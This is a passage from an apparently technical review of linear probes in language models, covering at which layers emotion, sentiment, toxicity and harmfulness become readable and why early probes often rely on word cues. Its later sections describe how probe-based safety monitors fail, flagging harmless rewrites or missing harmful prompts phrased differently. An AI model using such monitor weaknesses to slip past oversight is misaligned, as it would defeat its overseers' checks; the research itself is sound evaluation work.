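The same happened in real reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and every layer lowered it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy, while ablating random directions at every token lowered it by less than 1%. Nearly half of the direction's effect therefore depended on commas, even though the reviews weren't chosen for having commas after emotional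 phrases.

These ablations covered all layers at once, so they can't identify which layers represent sentiment. They do show that a probe that reads only the emotional words would miss information the model uses.

### Emotion across the layers

Later researchers studied named emotions instead of positive and negative tone. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained small MLP probes to classify about 400,000 short texts, mostly Reddit comments, as neutral or as one of six emotions. They probed five depths in each of two chat models.

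| Depth | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Accuracy peaks at 50% depth in the LLaMA model and at 75% in the Qwen model. Both peaks are shallow, and in LLaMA accuracy stays within one percentage point from the middle onward. With only five depths measured, the true maximum could lie between two of them. The labels are also not fully independent of the models, because a larger Qwen model assigned them all and wrote or rewrote many of the texts.

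The score at 0% is at chance level for seven classes because the probes, like Zhou and colleagues' classifiers, read a template token that is the same for every text.

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) instead averaged the vectors of all the tokens, and their accuracy curve for the same LLaMA model starts much higher. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, evenly divided among ten emotions, so chance was 10%. At the start of the curve, a linear probe on the averaged token vectors reached 54.5%. Accuracy peaked at 63.6% at layer 11 (relative depth 0.39), was similar from layer 8 to layer 17, and declined toward the final layers.

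They also trained a classifier on weighted word counts (TF-IDF), which record the words in a description but not their order. It scored 54.6%, or 44.6 points above chance, which is 83% of the best probe's 53.6-point margin. On this dataset, a probe could therefore score well by recognising little more than vocabulary.

The remaining nine points suggest that the layers add something, plausibly by combining words into a representation of a situation. The similarity between words such as "scared" and "frightened" probably doesn't explain the gap by itself, because the token vectors should already contain that information, and the probe on those vectors did no better than the word counts. But the test set had only 800 descriptions, so the gap is about 72 of them, and a word-count classifier might improve more than the probe with extra training data.

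The gap between hidden vectors and word counts also varies by emotion. The hidden vectors separated "furious" from "grateful" with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for word counts, and "devastated" from "sad" with 75.5%, compared with 66.7%. They had no advantage in separating "afraid" from "terrified", with 60.3% accuracy compared with 61.4% for word counts. The labels are part of the problem. One description labelled "terrified" says only that a tornado came through the area last week, and a human reader might just as well choose "afraid".

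### Early peaks

Some models show a very different curve. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extends this work to every layer of two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It computes a vector for each emotion, finds the main axis along which the vectors differ, and correlates that axis with valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The best correlations were 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, similar to the 0.81 reported for Claude.

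In Gemma, valence was strong in the early layers and collapsed later, while in Apertus it was absent early and emerged in the middle layers. So models don't all represent pleasantness at the same depth. Gemma's later layers may still represent valence, because its correlation with the main axis can fall when another property becomes dominant, even if a probe could still read valence accurately from a smaller axis.

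An early peak may also come from cues that have little to do with emotion. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) studied two causes of jealousy in eight models: whether another person did better, and whether the activity mattered to the narrator. For each cause, they wrote 200 pairs of short stories that differed only in that respect, computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer, and checked whether it ranked held-out pairs correctly. Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers and settled near 100% in the middle and late ones.

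Some factors peaked in very early layers, but probes trained there performed poorly when Shou and Guan applied them to later layers. They suspect the early probes relied on superficial cues such as sentence length.

Early probes may depend on superficial cues, but their failure to transfer between layers is weak evidence of this. Suppose layer 2 represents jealousy along the first coordinate and layer 20 represents it along the second. A probe trained at layer 2 would then fail at layer 20 even though both layers represent jealousy. Directions do change a lot with depth. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that toxicity directions from different layers mostly have cosine similarities below 0.5, especially in the early layers. Testing an early probe at the same layer on differently written texts would better show whether it depends on superficial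 cues.

### Emotion without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tried to remove the most obvious cue, emotion words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that convey an emotion only through events and behaviour. In one, a table is set for two as usual, one plate is untouched, and a photograph and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. There are twelve vignettes for each of eight emotions, spread over three topics; grief, for example, can follow a death, the end of a career or the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts cover the same topics without emotional content.

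Keeman trained linear probes on the base and chat versions of three models to detect whether a text was emotional and to name the emotion. For comparison, Keeman also ran the naming task on 80 crowdsourced descriptions that do contain emotion words. The table gives the layer at which detection peaked and the best AUROC for naming.

| Model | Detection reaches its maximum | Naming, with emotion words | Naming, without |
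|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Layer 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Layer 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Layer 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Layer 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

Every model detected emotional content almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.999, and reached that level between 9% and 38% of the way through its layers. Identifying the specific emotion was harder. AUROC for this task fell by 1% to 7% when the text had no emotion words, with the largest drops in the smallest models, and it peaked in the middle to late layers. Keeman concludes that models first detect emotional content, without needing emotion words, and later identify the emotion through a separate process that such words help somewhat.

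Removing parts of the network gave similar results for the smallest chat model. On texts with emotion words, removing a layer's attention update cut accuracy at naming the emotion by more than 20% in only one of the 16 layers. On the vignettes, it did so in 12. An explicit emotion word seems to let a small model skip much of the processing. The larger models mostly tolerated the loss of any one layer, so the difference between the two kinds of text nearly disappeared.

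#### How good are the controls?

Text without emotion words can still contain words that signal an emotion, as "urn" signals grief. Keeman checked the vignettes against a fixed list of about 20 to 25 terms per emotion and some general positive and negative words. Most contained no emotion terms, so a standard keyword tool would miss them. The check didn't test how well a classifier trained on the vignettes' own word counts would do, and a word-count classifier was the baseline that performed so well for Bollepally and colleagues.

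Keeman tested whether the detection probe was merely responding to vivid writing, since the emotional vignettes are more detailed than the neutral texts. Keeman wrote 24 detailed but unemotional texts about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and morning markets, and scored them with the probe from the 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model. At layer 10, the probe classified none of these texts as emotional. The average probability it gave them of being emotional was 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes.

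This control is useful, but it supports layer 10 rather than the early layers. Detection in the same model peaks at layer 4, but the average probability for the vivid texts was 0.32 at layer 0, with some texts above 0.5, and did not fall below 0.17 until layer 7. An early probe can therefore score perfectly on the original texts and still partly confuse vividness with emotion. The control texts also leave out human stakes, relationships and danger, so the probe might be detecting people in difficult situations, which is close to emotion but not quite the same.

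The topic control is inconclusive. If the vectors represent emotion, vignettes about grief should resemble each other even when their topics differ. Keeman tested this for eight emotions in six models, and none of the 48 results remained significant after correction for multiple testing. With four vignettes per topic, the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so the lack of significant results isn't evidence that the vectors don't represent emotion.

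Keeman's interpretation of the patching experiments is harder to accept. Patching vectors from texts with emotion words into runs on the vignettes succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of cases when the two emotions matched, and in all 17 cases when they differed. Keeman infers that the patch transfers a general signal of emotional importance, which helps the model name the emotion in the vignette. But Keeman defines success as a shift in the prediction toward the emotion of the source text. By that definition, a successful patch from a text about rage into one about grief would mean that rage itself had transferred, which contradicts Keeman's inference. The matched condition also had only eight pairs.

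One person wrote all the vignettes and both sets of neutral texts, and no independent panel checked which emotions readers saw in them. A difference in style between the emotional and neutral texts could help a probe in every model, so agreement among six models doesn't rule out that explanation. The study is good evidence that early detection doesn't require explicit emotion words, but weaker evidence that the first few layers represent the emotional meaning of a situation.

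### When does a toxicity score rise?

A probe's accuracy also says little about how the signal got there. Palit and colleagues trained difference-of-means probes for toxicity, sentiment and truthfulness, then traced which parts of the model produced the probes' scores. To describe when each signal forms, they looked for the layer with the steepest rise,

$$L_b = \arg\max_\ell\,(\bar s_\ell - \bar s_{\ell-1}),$$

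where $\bar s_\ell$ is the average probe score of the positive examples at layer $\ell$. They required this layer to have close to the best accuracy as well.

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B: layer (relative depth) | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: layer (relative depth) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 22 (0.88) | 90.0% | 14 (0.93) | 90.9% |
| Sentiment | 21 (0.84) | 80.1% | 15 (1.00) | 63.0% |
| Truthfulness | 14 (0.56) | 88.2% | 1 (0.07) | 55.2% |

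An accuracy of 55.2% is hardly better than guessing, so truthfulness in Llama may not be the very early signal it appears to be. The late results for sentiment are more surprising, because Palit and colleagues had given it as an example of an early signal.

A probe can work well before the layer where the score rises most steeply. In both models, toxicity was linearly readable from early layers, even though its score rose fastest near the end. The steepest rise also may not show where the concept forms, because the score is a projection that grows with the length of the vector. If every vector became 50% longer between two layers without changing direction, every score would rise by 50%, but the probe would classify just as well as before.

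### Two first-layer features

Palit and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to find out what produces the probe's scores. This separate network imitates the model's MLPs using sparse features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and a feature at one layer can contribute to MLP outputs at later ones. Researchers normally use transcoders to trace which features raised the logit of the next token, but Palit and colleagues traced which ones raised the probe's score.

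In Gemma, much of the toxicity score depended on two features in layer 0, each present in about half of the prompts. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity, the other to swear words and slurs. When either was active, the predicted distance from the probe's decision threshold changed by more than 17 points. Knowing which features were present in a prompt let the researchers predict the toxicity score fairly well at every layer, with a rank correlation of at least 0.66. So a probe in the middle of the network may largely be detecting information about words that was already present in layer 0.

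The training data probably encouraged this. The toxicity examples came from ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites. Palit and colleagues argue that the pairing prevents the probe from relying on topic, so that it has to isolate the intent to harm. The pairing does control for topic, but the polite rewrites usually remove the rude words, so a probe can separate the pairs by those words alone.

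Sentiment had no comparable pair of features. The presence of individual features predicted the sentiment score poorly, perhaps because the tone of a film review often depends on negation and metaphor. One informative feature responded to superlatives such as those in glowing reviews, but also to the same words in proper names.

The most influential feature for sentiment was the same layer-0 feature that Palit and colleagues associate with swear words and slurs. It was active in 87 of 100 film-review prompts, about equally for positive and negative ones, and they interpret it here as a marker of film-review language. A feature that is active in most film reviews can hardly be specific to slurs, so their account of the toxicity score needs further checking.

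### Probe scores and output words

The same tracing method can show whether the features that contribute to a probe's score also determine what the model writes. For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph of these features and another of the features that contribute to the next token. They then ablated the features found only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both. Each cell below gives Gemma's average probe score, followed by how often the most likely next token changed.

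| Features ablated | Toxicity | Sentiment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 / 0% | 28.3 / 0% | 41.9 / 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 / 0% | −12.1 / 0% | 29.8 / 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 / 100% | 28.7 / 100% | 41.8 / 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 / 38% | 0.6 / 30% | 2.9 / 67% |

For toxicity and sentiment, one of the first two ablations lowers the probe score without changing the next token, while the other changes the next token every time but barely affects the score. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and take it as evidence for separate mechanisms. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern for toxicity. A model can therefore contain a toxicity signal that a probe can read but that has little influence on the next token.

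The separation is less complete than those two rows suggest. The method selects features for the first ablation because they don't appear in the graph for the next token, so we would expect the token to stay the same. Ablating the shared features lowered Gemma's toxicity score slightly more than ablating the probe-only features did, and changed the next token in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, most of the score depended on shared features, which suggests that the model uses many of the same features to represent a fact and to choose its next word.

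The test also covers only one token. In the earlier example of the harassment report, the toxicity features may have no effect on the next word but still affect what the model writes a few sentences later, when it explains why the platform took the message down.

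## Why can a safety signal be readable so early?

Probes can detect harm, toxicity and emotional content within the first few layers because the words of a prompt often reveal its label, and a network needs very little computation to make information about those words available to a linear probe.

### The prompt already contains the information

Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, and the first vectors come from the prompt. Nothing else about the prompt enters along the way, and this limits what any layer can contain. Let $Y$ be the label, such as harmful or harmless, $S$ the text of the prompt, and $X_\ell$ all the vectors entering layer $\ell$, one per token. The mutual information

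$$I(Y; X_\ell) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_\ell)$$

is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the vectors are known. The data-processing inequality states that processing can lose information about the label but cannot add any:

$$I(Y; S) \;\ge\; I(Y; X_0) \;\ge\; I(Y; X_1) \;\ge\; \dots \;\ge\; I(Y; X_L).$$

If half the prompts in a dataset are harmful, the label "harmful" or "harmless" has one bit of uncertainty. When a prompt's text determines its label, the text contains that whole bit, and no layer can contain more information about the label.

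*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this inequality to BERT, an early language model from Google. It showed that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic label as the sentence itself, provided that different sentences never get identical vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in the kind of transformer behind current chat models, different prompts give different vectors with probability one, even at the last token alone. There were no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so rounding could in principle make two vectors identical.

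Later layers therefore don't gain information about harm, but they can make it easier to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. By the formula above, the messages already contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, and decrypting them only makes that information usable.

A layer can make a label easier for a linear probe to read without adding any information about it. For example, if harm can be identified only from the product of two coordinates, a linear probe may do no better than guessing. If an MLP then writes that product into a third coordinate, the probe's AUROC rises to 1.0.

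The depth at which a signal becomes readable depends on how much computation its label requires. Recognising "How do I build a bomb?" as harmful requires hardly any, while recognising a lie requires more because the network must first retrieve a fact.

### A linear probe can count words

Before layer 0, a prompt is just a list of token embeddings. Suppose a probe reads their average. Let $e(t_i)$ be the embedding of the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, and $n_v$ the number of times token $v$ occurs in the prompt. Then

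$$s = w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(t_i)\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^\top e(t_i) + b$$

$$\phantom{s} = \sum_{v} \frac{n_v}{n}\, c_v + b, \qquad \text{where } c_v = w^\top e(v).$$

The first line rewrites the score of the average as an average of scores, which is how *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines this type of probe. The second line groups identical tokens. Every token in the vocabulary has a fixed score $c_v$, and the probe adds up these scores, weighted by how often each token occurs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a word-count classifier with one learned weight per word as a baseline and describes it as the same kind of classifier as a probe.

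A classifier like this can weigh an alarming word against the other words in a prompt. Suppose "kill" scores 4, "Python" −3, "process" −2, "neighbour" 1 and everything else 0. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a noisy neighbour?" each have eight tokens, counting the question mark, and average −0.125 and 0.625 respectively. A threshold of 0 classifies both correctly, although the classifier has no representation of what either question means.

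The probe on embeddings has one advantage over word counts. It sets the scores of perhaps 100,000 tokens using a few thousand weights, so tokens with similar embeddings get similar scores. If "grenade" has an embedding close to that of "bomb", the probe can give it a high score even if the word never appeared in the training prompts. A word-count classifier would need training examples containing "grenade" to learn a weight for it.

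How well a classifier can predict a label from words alone depends on the label. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using counts of words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks. For sentiment it reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used a model's internal vectors. Toxic texts and jailbreaks often contain distinctive words, while sentiment can depend on how words combine, as in "not bad".

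*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than a probe. The researchers trained both on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, so the probe could have done better because it used context better, handled unfamiliar words better, or both.

Pimentel and colleagues measured how much context adds for two grammatical labels by comparing a multilingual BERT's vectors with fixed word embeddings, which ignore the rest of the sentence. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors had more estimated information about the label in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, the largest gain was in English, at 12% of the total uncertainty about the label. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible in theory, so the probes evidently missed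 some of the information in BERT's vectors. Even so, a label that seems to require context may be largely predictable from the words alone.

### What the average leaves out

Consider the questions "Can a guard stop a killer?" and "Can a killer stop a guard?" They contain the same seven tokens, so their embeddings have the same average:

$$\frac{1}{7}\big(e(\text{Can}) + 2e(\text{a}) + e(\text{guard}) + e(\text{stop}) + e(\text{killer}) + e(\text{?})\big).$$

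No probe on this average can separate the two questions, however complex it is, because it gets the same input for both. Adding a vector for each position to the embeddings, as some older models do, doesn't help because positions 1 to 7 contribute the same total to both questions.

Attention in layer 0 can break the tie. In the first question, the vector at "guard" can contain information only from "Can a guard". In the second, it can contain information from "Can a killer stop a guard". The average of the vectors after layer 0 can therefore differ between the two questions, which makes it possible, though not necessarily easy, to read who is stopping whom.

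Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested four models without chat training on sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared each sentence with a passive version that had the same meaning and with a version that swapped the two people. People's similarity ratings reflected who did what to whom, but the similarity of the models' vectors followed grammatical form. Denning and colleagues also found little evidence that any subset of the hidden units represented these roles, although some attention heads captured them robustly.

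The models had therefore extracted the roles somewhere, but they had little influence on the vectors as a whole. If the same is true of harmful requests, a probe trained on ordinary examples would find word cues much more easily than cues about who intends to do what to whom.

### The last token starts out empty

Many probes read only the last token, and there the early layers have a different job. As Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, note, it is common practice to insert a fixed template between the user's request and the start of the model's answer. The embedding of the template's last token therefore contains no information about the request:

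$$I\big(Y;\, x_0(T)\big) = 0,$$

where $T$ is the last position. This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, which applies to all the vectors of a layer together. A single position can gain information because attention copies it there from other positions.

The first chance to do so is the attention update of layer 0. Leaving out normalisation and a scaling constant, one attention head adds

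$$a_0(T) = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\, V x_0(t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q^\top k_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{q^\top k_u}}.$$

Here $V$ is a matrix of learned weights, the query $q$ comes from the last token, and the key $k_t$ comes from token $t$. The update is a weighted average of the transformed embeddings. The last token is the same in every prompt, so $q$ is too. If we ignore position, the key depends only on which token is at $t$. A linear probe on this update is therefore another word counter, but the head can give some words more weight than others. If "kill" scores 4 and the other tokens score 0, a plain average over eight tokens is 0.5. A head that puts half its attention on "kill" raises the score to 2.

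This is enough to explain why Zhou and colleagues' classifiers improved so sharply after layer 0, even if the network had not yet represented the request's meaning.

After layer 0, the guard and killer questions would still be nearly indistinguishable at the last token. If we ignore position, the sum has the same terms for both questions, so the last token's vector is identical. In real models, attention also depends on position, which can make the two vectors differ. By layer 1, the last token can attend to a vector at "guard" that already reflects the words before it, so the last token's vector can depend on the order of the nouns even without position information.

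Copying information to the last token may also explain part of the difference between attention and MLPs. Weng and colleagues measured how much each update helps a harmfulness probe just before the answer in chat models, and an MLP at that position can't bring in information from the request. The advantage they found for early attention is therefore weak evidence that attention recognises harm in any deeper sense. The pattern also held in base models. The last input token there varies more than a template token, but in many prompts it is just a full stop or a question mark.

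The template token may also help explain why the cosine curves of Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed no sign of harm in the lower layers. Its embedding adds a large shared component to every prompt's activation at the last position. This can keep the cosine similarity between prompts close to 1 even when a probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Early additions stay in the stream

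Information about the words that attention writes into the residual stream stays there unless later updates cancel it, but those updates can also make it harder to read. Suppose layer 0 adds 2 to the score along a direction $r$ for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the score varies within each class with a standard deviation of 0.2. The classes are then ten standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is practically 1.0. If later layers add unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 2, the classes are only about one standard deviation apart, and the AUROC along $r$ falls to about 0.76. A newly trained probe may avoid this drop by using a direction with less variation.

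Good performance in the middle of the network can therefore come from a word signal that has been in the residual stream since layer 0, as Palit and colleagues' results for toxicity suggest.

### From words to meaning?

A common picture of language models has the early layers handling words and the later ones meaning. It has support from older research. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight linguistic tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT. To find the depth at which each task became solvable, they gave a first probe only the embeddings, then trained further probes that could use one more layer each time. The gain from layer $\ell$ is

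$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}\big(P^{(\ell)}\big) - \text{Score}\big(P^{(\ell-1)}\big),$$

where $P^{(\ell)}$ is the probe that can use every layer up to $\ell$. Averaging the layer numbers, weighted by these gains, gives a typical depth for the task. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases and grammatical relations, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference, which is whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

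This order is an average over many examples, and it could reverse in individual sentences. In one about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city, and changed the label to an organisation, the team, only after the semantic role of "Toronto" had become clear. For many of the tasks, the largest gains came in the first seven layers. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to "heuristic shortcuts" that solve the easy cases. Information about meaning was spread over nearly the whole network.

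BERT reads a text in both directions and doesn't generate answers as chat models do. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied models that predict the next token, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy in most cases, but disturbing the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

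1. **Detokenization.** The model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** It builds up features of the text that may be useful later, and probes improve quickly.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle onward, many components together turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers remove features that would blur the prediction.

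They regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which fits the argument that a probe after layer 0 can still be mostly a word counter. They also found that attention concentrates more on the previous five tokens in early layers than in later ones. The last template token could still receive information from the request, because this finding is an average over heads and positions, and a probe can work even if only a small share of the attention reaches the important words.

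Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and several stages can overlap. The stages describe when a model builds features, and it can build new ones while keeping its information about the words.

### Word overlap misleads at every depth

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether information about words gives way to meaning as depth increases. They used triplets of texts, each with an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ that means the same, and a distractor $d$ that shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. One triplet is:

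- **Anchor:** "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- **Paraphrase:** "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- **Distractor:** "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

At every layer, they represented each text by either the average of its token vectors or its last token's vector, scaled to length 1. A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The success rate at layer $\ell$ is

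$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in\mathcal D} \mathbb 1\big[\,d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,d),\, d_\ell(p,d)\}\,\big],$$

where $d_\ell$ is the distance between two vectors and $\mathcal D$ the set of triplets. If all three distances were equally likely to be the smallest, the rate would be one third. The test covered Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, before and after instruction tuning, and two embedding models, which developers train specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together.

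Errors caused by shared words occurred at every depth, though they became less common in the later layers. Instruction-tuned models did about as well as their base versions up to about the middle of the network, then improved faster. The embedding models were nearly perfect on sentences about facts, where the distractor names a different person or place, but they struggled with image captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed. Even training for similarity of meaning had not fully solved the problem that the guard and killer questions illustrate.

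Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the input token from the vector at its own position. The probes' accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. It should have fallen steadily if the layers simply replaced information about words with information about meaning. Performance on several tests of meaning, including text classification and retrieval, also dipped at roughly 40% to 60% of the depth and then recovered. Performance on clustering and reranking tests did not dip there.

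Shared words caused the most errors around the depth where the words themselves were hardest to recover. These results can both hold because the token probe and the triplet test measure different things. The token probe has to pick one exact token from the whole vocabulary, and its design favours information still in a format close to the input embeddings. The triplet test depends on which texts are closest overall. A vector may no longer distinguish "spoon" from "fork" well enough for the probe, while two captions about a child, a spoon and a cupcake still lie close together.

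A further experiment on a Gemma model tested how well a linear probe could identify the sense in which a word was used, the kind of distinction needed to tell killing a process from killing a person. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and then partly recovered, but it was no higher in the later layers than in the early ones. Many words have one dominant sense, so an early probe could do well by learning each word's usual sense. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple progression from words to meaning across the layers.

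Despite the dip in the middle layers, probes for safety signals can work well there, as many of the harm and deception probes did in other experiments. The triplet test compares whole vectors, so like a cosine curve it can miss a difference along one direction. Text classification did use trained probes, but Rizwan and colleagues averaged the results over three datasets, only one of which concerned toxicity.

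The results count against the assumption that a probe on a deeper layer must be responding to meaning. Word information persists through the network, and a probe can use it whenever that information predicts the label in the training data. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) mostly read the last token at the last layer, and they failed to generalise to new kinds of data.

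## Does the early signal track words or meaning?

Most harmful prompts contain alarming words and most everyday prompts don't, so a probe that detects those words is hard to distinguish from one that detects harm. The two give different results on harmless prompts like "How do I kill a Python process?". Tests with such prompts show that ordinary probes depend heavily on words and phrasing, whichever layer they read. Probes trained on better-matched prompts recover some of the information that ordinary probes miss, and they tend to work best beyond the first third of the network.

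### Near-perfect probes and harmless rewrites

*False Sense of Security* trained SVM probes on the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined a collection of malicious prompts, such as AdvBench, with a harmless one, such as Alpaca. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections. But a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short word sequences usually scored above 95%, and never below 84%.

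The probes did much worse on collections they had not seen, catching between 0% and 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. The paper reports these figures as accuracy, but both collections contain only malicious prompts, so they are catch rates at one fixed threshold, which can make a probe look worse than it is. For example, one probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 42% of AdvBench and wrongly flagged 14% of Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC would be about 0.73, which is poor but well above guessing.

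The threshold can't explain the worst results, though. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts and only 0.4% of AdvBench. The probe may simply have learned to flag questions, since its malicious training examples came from a collection called ForbiddenQuestions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands.

To find out what the probes respond to, the researchers had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8–37% of these rewrites as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, and the probes' accuracy on those from AdvBench and HarmBench rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. So the phrasing of a typical malicious prompt was often enough to make the probes classify a harmless prompt as harmful.

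Alarming words had a similar effect. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, including one about killing a Python process, and 200 harmful prompts with similar wording. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts.

The rewrites are an imperfect test because some may be odd English that resembles neither class. The instructions to GPT-4o called for substitutes that sounded or looked like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Paraphrasing probably made some of the rewrites more natural, which may account for part of the recovery.

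### Do deeper layers fix the problem?

The researchers also compared probes on the first, middle and last layers. They trained the probes on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, a collection of malicious prompts, then tested them on AdvBench.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy on familiar collections | Share of AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
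| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

Probes on the middle and last layers caught 8 to 18 percentage points more of AdvBench than the first-layer probe did, but none caught half of it. The gain may not reflect better discrimination, because the comparison omits each layer's false alarms, and a probe that flags more of everything also catches more harmful prompts. Moving a probe deeper is therefore not enough to stop it from relying on the style of its training data. Changing the type of classifier didn't help much either, as logistic regression and a small MLP also failed on most of the harmless rewrites.

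### Is the fault in the layer or in the training data?

*False Sense of Security* concludes that the probes learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. That is a reasonable conclusion about the probes, but the layers may still contain information about harm.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 3 for prompts phrased like AdvBench and −3 for prompts phrased like Alpaca. The second is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. In the training data, every harmful prompt is at (3, 1) and every harmless one at (−3, −1). An SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin, and here its weights are proportional to (3, 1).

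| Prompt | Vector | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful original | (3, 1) | 10 | Correctly flagged |
| Harmless rewrite with the same phrasing | (3, −1) | 8 | Wrongly flagged |
| Harmless rewrite after paraphrasing | (−3, −1) | −10 | Correctly passed |
| Harmful prompt phrased like Alpaca | (−3, 1) | −8 | Missed |

This probe fails on the rewrites and recovers on the paraphrases, as the real ones did, even though the second coordinate separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. A probe trained on all four kinds of prompt would have weights proportional to (0, 1) and make no mistakes. When the two training collections differ in both phrasing and harm, the data don't determine which difference the probe should use.

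The paper's results suggest that the models had the missing information. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of each collection correctly. The models had not been fitted to the pairs of collections that misled the probes. But this check used the original prompts, which word counts also classify well, and not the harmless rewrites. Asking a model to judge a prompt may also make it compute something that it doesn't compute when it simply reads the request. The check is therefore weak evidence of what a given layer contains in normal use.

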